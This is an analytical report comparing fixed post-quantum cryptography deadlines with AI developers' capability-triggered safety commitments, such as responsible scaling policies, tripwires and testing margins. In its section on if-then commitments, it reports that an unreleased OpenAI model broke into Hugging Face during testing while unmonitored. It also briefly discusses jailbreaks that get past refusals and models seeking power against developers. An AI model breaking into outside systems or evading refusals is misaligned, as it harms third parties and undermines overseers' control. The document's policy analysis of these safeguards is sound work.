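Guidance can still have some force when regulators and customers use it. The NCSC wrote its dates for regulators as well as companies, and a regulator with powers over banks could ask each bank for its 2028 plan. Customers can put the dates into contracts. The NCSC also warns that organisations that move late will be running large amounts of outdated technology after everyone else has changed. Even so, a British company has a less clear reason to act than a vendor of military routers has under the NSA's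 purchasing rule.

### Discouraged first, forbidden later

NIST's dates apply to algorithms rather than products or organisations. In their 2024 draft, Moody and colleagues proposed to retire the old public-key methods in two steps. Agencies may still use a *deprecated* algorithm, but the owner of the data has to consider the risk and decide whether to accept it. They may no longer use a *disallowed* algorithm for the stated purpose. NIST has a separate category, legacy use, for reading old files and checking old signatures.

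NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry, reproduced the draft's dates for digital signatures. NIST would deprecate RSA and its elliptic-curve equivalent after 2030 at the lowest permitted strength, which for RSA means 2,048-bit keys, and would disallow them at every strength after 2035.

The first step was less strict than NIST's earlier plan to forbid the weakest keys outright from January 2031 because ordinary computers were getting faster. Under that plan, a company might have had to move from 2,048-bit to 3,072-bit RSA by 2031 and then stop using RSA by 2035. NIST relaxed the 2031 date so that organisations could move directly to PQC.

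Moody and colleagues published the final version on 27 October 2026, in support of a June 2026 executive order and a budget office memorandum, M-26-15, that put the most sensitive federal systems first. The final version is stricter than the draft in that, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), it deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms after 2030 at all approved key sizes.

NIST's timetable is for federal agencies, but gHale (2026), in *Roadmap to Quantum Transition*, expects it to affect organisations that work with the government as well. The timetable also allows for earlier dates, which NIST planned to set separately for particular uses, depending on how much damage a CRQC could do in each and whether suitable products existed.

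### Where 2035 came from

None of these bodies published a forecast of the threat and worked back from it to a date. The NSA wrote that it "does not know when there will be a CRQC" and that experts disagree significantly. It said it was acting anyway because some military systems will be in use for decades, and their data will need protection for decades after that.

The NCSC chose 2035 because it judged that ten years from 2025 was enough time for standards to appear, for companies to build products and for most organisations to adopt them. It also based the intermediate dates on how long the work takes. It expects a large organisation to need two to three years to find its vulnerable systems and write a plan, and another two to three for the first migrations. Taking the longer figure each time gives 2028 and 2031.

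Biden gave no reason for 2035, but another passage in the memorandum suggests a similar calculation. It sets the goal of moving as many systems as possible within a decade of the first NIST standards. The White House expected those standards by 2024, so the decade would end in 2034, a year before the main target.

The NSA and NIST then took 2035 from Biden's memorandum but described it in firmer terms. Biden wanted to remove as much risk as was feasible by that date. Federal News Network's *NSA releases 'post-quantum' guidance for national security system owners, operators and vendors* quotes the NSA's 2022 announcement, in which the agency wrote that it expected national security systems to finish the move by 2035. In the NIST draft, Moody and colleagues quoted Biden's full sentence, including the qualifier, but introduced 2035 as the main target for "completing the migration". Neither agency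 changed the law, but a supplier who relied on their summaries would see a firmer date than the president had set.

Purchasing cycles had more influence on the intermediate dates. The NSA tied its requirements to when vendors renew a product's validation and when agencies buy new equipment. Its aim, according to NSA slides on the suite, was that complying should not be difficult "while staying within normal acquisition processes".

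Four schedules share the year 2035, but this is poor evidence about when a CRQC will arrive. The date in two of them comes from a third, and the date in the fourth is based on adding up the time needed for the work.

Counting forward from today can make sense, because an organisation with secrets that must last for decades should finish as soon as it can, whatever the forecast. That argument supports 2035 only for organisations that cannot finish sooner. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reports that Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft all aim to finish by 2029. They write much of their own software, so a hospital or a power company might not be able to match them, but 2035 was clearly not the earliest possible date for everyone.

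For forged signatures, where there is no harm until the machine exists, the best-date formula shows what 2035 implies. At the best date, the ratio of the yearly loss from exposure, *h*, to the yearly cost of being early, *c*, is (1 − *F*)/*F*. The low and high ten-year averages from Mosca and Piani's 2025 survey give:

- at 28%, *h*/*c* = 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6
- at 49%, *h*/*c* = 0.51/0.49, or about 1.0

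On these forecasts, 2035 is the best date only if a year of exposure to forgery is between 1 and 2.6 times as bad as a year of protecting systems too early. With the lower forecasts of the 2024 survey, the range is about 1.9 to 4.3. Ratios this low might be about right for the signatures on a library's catalogue, but they are hard to believe for software updates to military equipment. The NSA evidently thought so too, since it set 2030 as the date for signatures on those updates.

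### Too late and too hard

Some critics wanted NIST to move faster. On the day the draft came out, Mike Gardiner replied to Moody (2024) on a public mailing list, in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. Under the draft, the stronger versions of RSA would have been fully acceptable until the end of 2035 and forbidden after that. Gardiner found it odd to treat an algorithm as acceptable a few months before banning it, and asked why NIST did not deprecate them all in 2030 or 2033. The final version deprecates them all after 2030.

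Dawson (2025), in *U.K. NCSC's Post-Quantum Migration Timeline*, doubted that organisations could keep up and asked whether the British dates were "overly optimistic". The NCSC had compared the migration to any large technology transition, and Dawson suspected that it might have done so partly to calm people's fears.

The figures on past and planned migrations support the doubters. NIST estimates that moving from a standard to full use takes 10 to 20 years, so standards published in 2024 would be in full use between 2034 and 2044. The 2035 target is near the early end of that range. Campbell estimates that a large company needs 12 to 15 years or more, so one starting in 2025 would finish in 2037 at the earliest. The NCSC's ten years may still be enough for most systems, but only if this migration goes better than many earlier ones, even though it is larger.

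The NCSC expects some technologies to finish late, and it names two difficult areas. One is the system of certificates that lets a browser confirm a website's identity. No single body runs it, and as of March 2025 its members had not agreed on how to add post-quantum signatures without breaking older software. The other is industrial control, where some equipment still uses protocols that never met modern cryptographic standards. Sensors in remote places may be hard to reach or impossible to upgrade.

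Critics who call 2035 too late and critics who call it too early can both be right. If a CRQC arrives in 2032 and a power company cannot finish before 2037, a 2035 deadline falls three years after the threat arrives and two years before the company can meet it. No other date would solve that problem, so the company can only decide which systems to protect first. All these schedules allow for this by setting earlier dates for the systems that are most sensitive or hardest to change.

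Money also limits the pace. The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated that moving priority federal systems between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars, or roughly $700 million a year, excluding national security systems. Such an estimate needs an end date because the cost depends on how much equipment agencies can replace on their normal schedule and how much they must scrap early. The NCSC gave no figure for Britain, but warned that the cost to an organisation could be significant and that the preparation needs its own budget.

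### How a date helps people act together

A router manufacturer has little reason to spend money on PQC before customers ask for it, and customers cannot buy PQC routers until someone makes them. Both also depend on the organisations that write communication protocols. According to the NCSC, several of these waited for NIST's final algorithms before starting, and most had still not committed to a timetable in early 2025. Both ends of an encrypted connection must also support the new algorithms, so a bank that upgrades its servers gains nothing on a connection to a customer whose software supports only the old ones.

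A public date lets each of them start without waiting for the others. A manufacturer that needs two years to develop a compliant router can work back from 1 January 2027 and start by the beginning of 2025. A finance department can budget for the expense in a particular year. gHale reports that Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's work on the standards, said that knowing when an algorithm will stop being allowed "can help an organization plan". The NCSC suggests that organisations publish their own intentions and timetable so that suppliers can anticipate demand.

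None of these people needs an opinion about when a CRQC will arrive. Two purchasing officers must buy the same kind of router in 2027 even if one expects a CRQC within ten years and the other thinks that very unlikely.

A capability trigger is much harder for suppliers to plan around than a fixed date. If agencies did not have to abandon RSA until two years after a quantum computer first factored a 1,024-bit number, a router manufacturer could not tell whether customers would want a quantum-resistant model in 2029 or 2045. Developing one now might bring no return for many years, so the manufacturer would have good reason to wait. Once the trigger was met, everyone would have to start at the same time, and two years would not be nearly enough.

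A published date can shorten the lead time *L*. Suppose protocol standards take three years, products another two and installation four more. If nobody starts until the trigger is met, the work takes nine years. If a published date has already led to the standards and products, only the four years of installation remain. A government that relies on a trigger alone therefore needs a longer warning, because suppliers have little reason to prepare before the trigger is met.

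This advantage does not depend on choosing the right year, since manufacturers could have planned for 2034 or 2036 as easily as for 2035. But a shared date can make everyone late together. If a CRQC arrives in 2031, the organisations that planned carefully for 2035 will all be exposed during the same four years.

Official dates do not explain everything suppliers have done. Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft chose a year well before 2035, and Microsoft has warned that a CRQC could arrive within five years, according to Coker. Companies that fear the threat may act without a deadline. The date matters more for the many suppliers and customers who have no view about quantum computing or would prefer somebody else to go first.

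Some AI safeguards need far less coordination. A developer can hold back an unreleased model without help from a supplier, a standards body or a company at the other end of a connection, so for this safeguard it matters little that a capability trigger gives others no date to plan around.

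## How if-then commitments turn a capability into a duty

An if-then commitment tries to settle in advance when a developer may have to hold back a model and when it can stop holding it back. Karnofsky's version in the Carnegie Endowment primer needs tests of how close a model is to the capability, in addition to the capability itself, the safeguards and the delay. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and wrote the primer to win support for it, but he also discusses its weak points at length.

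### From a weapon to a safeguard

One example is the ability to coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. "Novice" is too vague to test, so Karnofsky describes a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. A model has the capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky uses the term "tripwire" for a capability that triggers a commitment.

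The attacker could get the advice in two ways. One is to talk the model into giving it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get past the refusals. The other is to steal the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and train the refusals away. The commitment therefore has two requirements for a model with the capability:

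- The developer may offer it only in ways in which a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice.
- The developer may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

A developer can test its safeguards by having a red team try to break them, and accept the safeguards only if the team fails. For security against theft, the research institute RAND has published guidelines on how much is needed to stop different kinds of thief.

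Developers cannot test for the capability by letting novices build a real weapon, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Novices could attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty. Human experts could play the part of the AI in a chat with novices, and researchers could then test real models on the points where the novices got stuck. The cheapest substitute is a set of questions about chemistry and biology.

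Cheap tests are much easier than making a weapon, so failing one is more informative than passing it. A model that knows little biology cannot coach an attacker, but one that answers every question might still be unable to. Karnofsky (2024) therefore proposes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that each tripwire have a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. For this tripwire, the model might have to walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeds, no practical test could still rule out the capability, so the developer should act as if the model has it.

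Until a developer can meet both requirements, it must not release the model or even keep it. Training a large model only to delete it would waste a lot of money, so in practice the developer would pause training once tests showed that the tripwire was near.

Few capabilities justify a rule this demanding. Karnofsky argues that developers should adopt quick, cheap safeguards as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without waiting for a trigger. To justify a trigger, a capability must also carry at least a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion, even after society has reacted. Fraud probably fails this test because banks would notice the early cases and improve their defences before losses grew that large.

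Six candidates remain. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: coaching a novice to build them, and helping a state with moderate resources build far more damaging ones. Two concern hacking: strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The last two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

### Paying only if the danger appears

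Under an if-then commitment, a developer doesn't have to use expensive safeguards unless its models gain the capability that triggers them. This can save a lot of money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now requires close monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they use. A deadline that required this monitoring for every model would add the same percentage to the computing for many models that pose little danger.

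Before the trigger, however, the developer still has to test every model that might be close to it and start work on any safeguard that takes years to build. Karnofsky counts this as a benefit, because a company that expects the capability in a certain number of years can plan its research and hiring around it. The primer quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. But such a plan needs a forecast of when the capability will arrive, which a trigger was supposed to make unnecessary. The developer can wait for the trigger before using a safeguard, but still needs a forecast to decide when to start developing it.

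Waiting also goes wrong when a developer misjudges its own model. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities, according to Constantin. A rule requiring monitoring on all large training runs from a certain date would have covered the model regardless of how capable its developers thought it was.

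The other argument for if-then commitments is that people can agree on them today even if they disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 100. One director puts the chance that the next few models will need it at 90%, and another puts it at 5%. If the company buys it now, the second director thinks the money is almost certainly wasted. If the company commits to using it only when a model has the capability, the first director expects it to pay 90 on average and the second expects 5, plus the cost of tests. Both can sign as long as both think the safeguard is worth 100 once the danger is real.

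The American and British encryption schedules also work without agreement about when a CRQC will arrive, but an organisation that thinks one will never arrive still has to follow them in full. An if-then commitment requires much less of that organisation.

The two directors still need to trust the tests, which is harder for the one who expects danger soon. A sceptic has less reason to care how often the tests miss a dangerous capability. Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that no test can fully rule out a capability, and that the framework will probably never be cautious enough for some people who think the risk is huge and imminent.

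Disagreement can also return when the capability is close. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to reach the threshold for automated AI research is for AI capabilities to improve at twice their normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic clarified or revised this definition in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

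*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

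People can agree for years on a rule triggered by a capability and then disagree about whether it has taken effect. A fixed date, such as 1 January 2027, avoids this dispute.

### From a proposal to company policy

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to define and publicly argue for what they called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first company policy that September. It was modeled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms, with stricter precautions for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. OpenAI followed with its own policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024.

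Sixteen companies made a broader promise around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the text quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, each company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it would stay below them and describe what it would do if it could not. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The deadline for writing the triggers was therefore fixed, but each company could choose its own triggers, with advice from governments and other trusted bodies.

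According to GovAI, these frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### One threshold in three policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for helping novices make weapons. Anthropic's current wording dates from July 2026. The OpenAI column below follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026 despite having announced a rewrite. The last column describes the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company has since revised.

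| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A non-expert |
| What they can do with it | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Develop a known biological threat |
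| Compared with | No stated baseline | Tools available in 2021 | "Other means" |
| What the company must do | Maintain or improve its existing protections | Secure the model during development and add safeguards against misuse before release | Choose safeguards case by case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company |

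The choice of baseline can affect whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a rival releases a model that can coach novices through making a weapon. The "other means" now include that model, so an equally dangerous new model adds little by comparison and might not cross the threshold. OpenAI avoids this by comparing every model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic does something similar in a separate threshold for novel weapons, giving a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

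The three companies write "significantly" or "meaningful" instead of giving a number like Karnofsky's 10%, so much depends on who interprets the words. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board. They need the board's approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the risk unavoidable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. In both companies, the people who decide whether a trigger has been met are also responsible for the sales that a delay would lose. A vendor of military routers can't make this kind of decision itself, because the NSA sets the rules for its products.

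The required safeguards are similar in kind. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content, and lets some trusted users work without them. It also limits access to its models' weights and pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. This is Anthropic's plan for itself. It separately recommends an industry-wide standard under which each developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard at this threshold but does not guarantee it.

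The policies differ most on delay. Under its policy, OpenAI can keep developing a model that reaches the novice threshold if its security is good enough, but cannot release it until the safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise early-warning tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Anthropic's current promise to delay covers only models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor who has one, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with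 the weakest protections set the pace.

Karnofsky had allowed for this problem with an escape clause, under which a developer may drop its commitment if a rival that ignores such rules is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic, by contrast, has to delay only once it is confident that its rivals are behind or careful. A developer that doesn't know what its rivals are doing therefore has to wait under Karnofsky's rule but not under Anthropic's.

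Anthropic can still pause when its policy does not require it to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

### Building in warning time

Models can improve between tests, so a company that tests every three months may notice a new capability almost three months late. If its trigger is set at the dangerous level, the company will learn of the danger only when it arrives or later. The remedy is to test at regular intervals and set the trigger lower, leaving a safety margin.

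Anthropic's first policy required the company to test again after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of improvements to a model it had already trained. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the method, so a method that is twice as efficient counts as twice the computing. The policy also included a buffer: the tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from the dangerous level.

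Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows steadily by a factor of ten each year. Growing by a factor of six then takes log 6 / log 10 = 0.78 years, or 9.3 months. The safeguards take six months to build, and the company tests every three months. In the worst case, a model crosses the alarm level the day after a test, and nobody notices for three months. That leaves 9.3 − 3 = 6.3 months, just enough for the safeguards. With the margin measured in time, a company that wants to be sure of finishing needs:

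- margin ≥ testing interval + lead time

A margin that covers only the lead time is almost useless. The next table uses the same three-month interval and six-month lead time, on the assumption that a model is equally likely to cross the alarm level at any time between two tests.

| Margin | Warning time | Chance that the safeguards are ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 to 6 months | 0% |
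| 7 months | 4 to 7 months | 33% |
| 8 months | 5 to 8 months | 67% |
| 9 months | 6 to 9 months | 100% |

A larger margin costs more, because the company starts work earlier and may build safeguards against a capability that takes years to arrive.

Faster progress shrinks the margin. If effective compute grew a hundredfold each year, the sixfold buffer would last only 4.7 months. Tests every three months would then guarantee 1.7 months of warning, and the safeguards would be more than four months late unless the company paused. Automated AI research could shrink the margin in this way even if nobody changed the thresholds.

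In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold figure. With tenfold yearly growth and the new interval, even the old buffer would have left only 3.3 months of guaranteed warning. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic said that its latest tests had finished three days late and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had also found that a three-month cycle led to rushed work and that the science was not good enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

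These are fair reasons. A slower and more careful test may lower the miss rate enough to make up for the lost warning. But without a stated margin, outsiders cannot check whether the warning leaves enough time to put the safeguards in place.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. OpenAI tests its models during development and before release. At both companies, therefore, a new model prompts some of the testing, which helps when progress is uneven.

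### A trigger that regulators can count

Capability tests are hard to write into law because the results depend on who runs them and how hard they try. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the amount of computation in training, which is easier to measure. Regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

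A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at six times the number of its parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

- 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is just over the threshold, and its developer can work this out before training begins. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

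Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability. As methods improve, developers need less of it to reach the same result. Anthropic uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as an example when defining its research threshold. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, far below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can change that threshold, but someone has to notice that it is out of date. The threshold can also cover a model that used a great deal of compute but turns out to be harmless.

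Such mistakes are easier to accept because the law mainly requires the developer to examine and manage the risks. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary tests and paperwork. If crossing the threshold meant an automatic halt, a measure this crude would be much harder to defend.

### When nobody has the safeguard

Organisations that replace their encryption know roughly what to install, but an AI developer may not know what safeguards to put in place. Karnofsky names several that would be difficult to achieve, including refusals that users cannot get around and assurance that a model is not seeking power against its developers' wishes. In 2024 it was unclear how or when anyone could reliably provide that assurance. If a trigger is met and the safeguard does not exist, a developer that takes the commitment seriously can only stop.

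OpenAI's framework includes an if-then commitment for biology. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for such a model.

Anthropic's closest threshold is a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. For such a model, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, study the most worrying paths to a weapon and advise policymakers, but it does not promise to halt.

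OpenAI soon had to apply its own rule to hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra and put its largest training run on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and set out the stronger safeguards it would need. OpenAI produced the missing standard quickly, but the company both wrote it and judged whether Astra met it.

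Karnofsky sees the lack of safeguards as a reason to make commitments early. A company that will have to stop without a safeguard has a strong reason to pay for the research now, and companies might start to compete on safety if they could not release their best models without it. Some of the work would be useful even if companies had picked the wrong threats, since good security for model weights protects against many kinds of misuse. Karnofsky also argues that companies should plan their safeguards before a full analysis is done, because they are already building stronger models without one.

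In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments may not be enough. If dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, the commitments may be too immature to contain them, and voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing towards large profits. He expects that regulation, and probably international coordination, will have to take over.

This reply is convincing for better security, because engineers know much of what to do and mainly need time and money. It is weaker for the risk that a model seeks power, because nobody can say how long the research will take. No safety margin is certain to cover an unknown lead time, and a halt could last for years.

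A fixed date would not solve this. Suppose a law required every large developer to have jailbreak-proof models by 1 January 2028, and nobody had invented them by then. Developers would either break the law and carry on or withdraw their models, so the law would protect people only if it also required a halt.

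## Telling in time that the trigger has been reached

A capability trigger helps only if someone notices the capability early enough to finish the work. For quantum computers, this requires a sign that reliably appears years before the first machine that can break encryption, and for AI, it requires a test that shows what a model can do before it does harm.

### How large a quantum computer would have to be

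The natural thing to watch is the size of quantum computers. They store information in qubits, the counterpart to the bits of an ordinary computer. Physical qubits, such as atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, make errors so often that engineers have to combine many of them into one dependable logical qubit.

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key has fallen quickly. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, researchers put it at a billion in 2012. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million, and *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) lowered it to under a million. The estimate thus fell about a thousandfold in 13 years, halving about every 16 months.

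The last two estimates assume the same hypothetical machine. Its qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours, one operation in a thousand goes wrong, and the machine checks for errors every microsecond. The twentyfold drop between 2019 and 2025 therefore came from better methods rather than better hardware, mainly an algorithm that computes an approximate result instead of an exact one, and denser ways of storing logical qubits.

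In March 2026 two papers looked at elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web and most cryptocurrencies. Its keys are far shorter than RSA keys of equal strength against ordinary computers, so a smaller quantum computer can break them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit key in about 20 minutes, assuming the same kind of grid and the same error rate as Gidney. An earlier estimate, for a machine that computes with light, was about 9 million qubits.

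Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, estimated a much lower number of qubits for a different kind of machine. Most of them work at Oratomic, a start-up that builds quantum computers from atoms. Lasers hold and move the atoms, so atoms that start far apart can interact. This allows error-correcting codes that store about one logical qubit for every three or four physical ones, whereas a flat grid often needs hundreds. The design assumes one error per thousand operations and an error check every millisecond. A recent experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds for each check.

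| Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048-bit RSA (2019) | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| 2,048-bit RSA (2025) | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid |
| 256-bit elliptic curve (2026) | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Superconducting grid |
| 256-bit elliptic curve (2026) | About 10,000 | About 3 years | Movable atoms |
| 256-bit elliptic curve (2026) | About 26,000 | About 10 days | Movable atoms |
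| 2,048-bit RSA (2026) | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |

The three-year figure comes from Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, which adds that the 10,000-qubit machine would take 120 years to break an RSA key. Maria Violaris, a physicist outside the project, told the magazine that this small design mostly combines techniques that laboratories have already demonstrated separately. The faster designs depend on more speculative advances.

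All these numbers are for machines that nobody has built. In May 2026 Google's best processor had 105 qubits. One laboratory had trapped 6,100 atoms, which looks close to 10,000, but had not yet computed anything with them. Cain and colleagues cite error-corrected computations on atoms that used up to 500 qubits.

Suppose a government had decided in 2019 to start replacing its encryption when someone built a machine with a million qubits. An attack then seemed to need twenty times as many, so the margin looked generous. By 2025 a million qubits were enough to break RSA, and by March 2026 half a million were enough to break elliptic-curve cryptography. The margin disappeared while the largest relevant machines had at most about a thousand qubits.

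The government could instead have tied its trigger to the lowest published estimate and started work when a machine reached a twentieth of it. A twentieth of the Oratomic estimate is 500 qubits, so a machine that is nowhere near able to attack anything would already have met the trigger. The rule would adjust as the mathematics improved, but it would depend heavily on which paper the government believed.

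### Why nobody has factored 21

A government could ignore the estimates and watch which numbers quantum computers factor. A quantum computer factored 15 in 2001, but Gidney (2025) points out in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* that none had properly factored 21 by August 2025.

The reason is that 15 is a freakishly easy number. Shor's algorithm spends most of its effort on a series of multiplications, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the number it wants to factor. The multipliers come from squaring again and again. Starting from 2, they are:

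- for 15: 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- for 21: 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4

Multiplying by 1 takes no work, so the machine can skip most of the calculation for 15. Multiplying by 4 is also easy in that case, because it only swaps some bits. For 21, the machine has to do nearly all the multiplications in full. Gidney counted 21 two-qubit operations in the circuit that factored 15 and 2,405 in a circuit for 21, about 115 times as many.

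If each operation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the chance of getting through without an error is:

- for 15: 0.999²¹, or about 98%
- for 21: 0.999²⁴⁰⁵, or about 9%

An attack on a real elliptic-curve key needs at least 70 million operations of a more complicated kind, so without error correction it has practically no chance of succeeding. Error correction spreads each logical qubit over many physical ones and checks them repeatedly, so the machine can repair errors before they accumulate. This works only if the physical qubits are accurate enough. Once they are, using more of them makes each logical qubit more reliable.

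Progress could then be fast. On an ordinary computer, the best known attack on an elliptic-curve key takes twice as long for every two bits added to the key. A 256-bit key therefore takes 2¹¹² times as long to break as a 32-bit key, a number with 34 digits, so people see decades of small records before anything important breaks. The quantum attack described by Babbush and colleagues needs about 4.5 logical qubits per bit, or roughly 144 for a 32-bit key and 1,150 for a 256-bit key, which is only eight times as many. The calculation also gets longer, but by a far smaller factor than on an ordinary computer.

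They therefore reject a proposal to measure progress by breaking keys of increasing length, from 6 bits upwards. If a team solves its engineering problems before it can break a 32-bit key, it may break a 256-bit key soon afterwards. They would treat a public break of a 32-bit key as a "potential signal that PQC adoption has already failed".

That conclusion assumes the engineering problems have already been solved. A machine eight times as large may need new wiring, cooling or ways of linking several processors, and each could take years to develop. In that case a 32-bit break would give useful warning. Nobody knows which case is right, so a government relying on this sign would be guessing how much warning it had.

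The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the lack of factoring records shows very little. In *Before we start on quantum*, he compares people who mock the factoring of 15 with someone dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks the field has stalled, but it doesn't help estimate the date, because a project that was never going to work would also have produced no explosion in 1944.

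### The sceptics and the false records

Some claimed records are much larger than 21. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) satirized these records in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, matching them with a program for a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog that barked three times.

Gutmann and Neuhaus's targets included a 2024 claim to have factored 2,048-bit RSA numbers. The two primes behind each number differed by only 2 or 6, which makes the problem trivial. For example, adding 1 to 3,599 gives 3,600, which is 60 squared, so the factors of 3,599 are 60 − 1 and 60 + 1, or 59 and 61. The same trick factored each of the 2,048-bit numbers in about 16.5 seconds on the old computer. Nobody generates real RSA keys from primes this close together. Gutmann and Neuhaus found that other records used a similar trick, or relied mostly on ordinary computers or prior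 knowledge of the answer.

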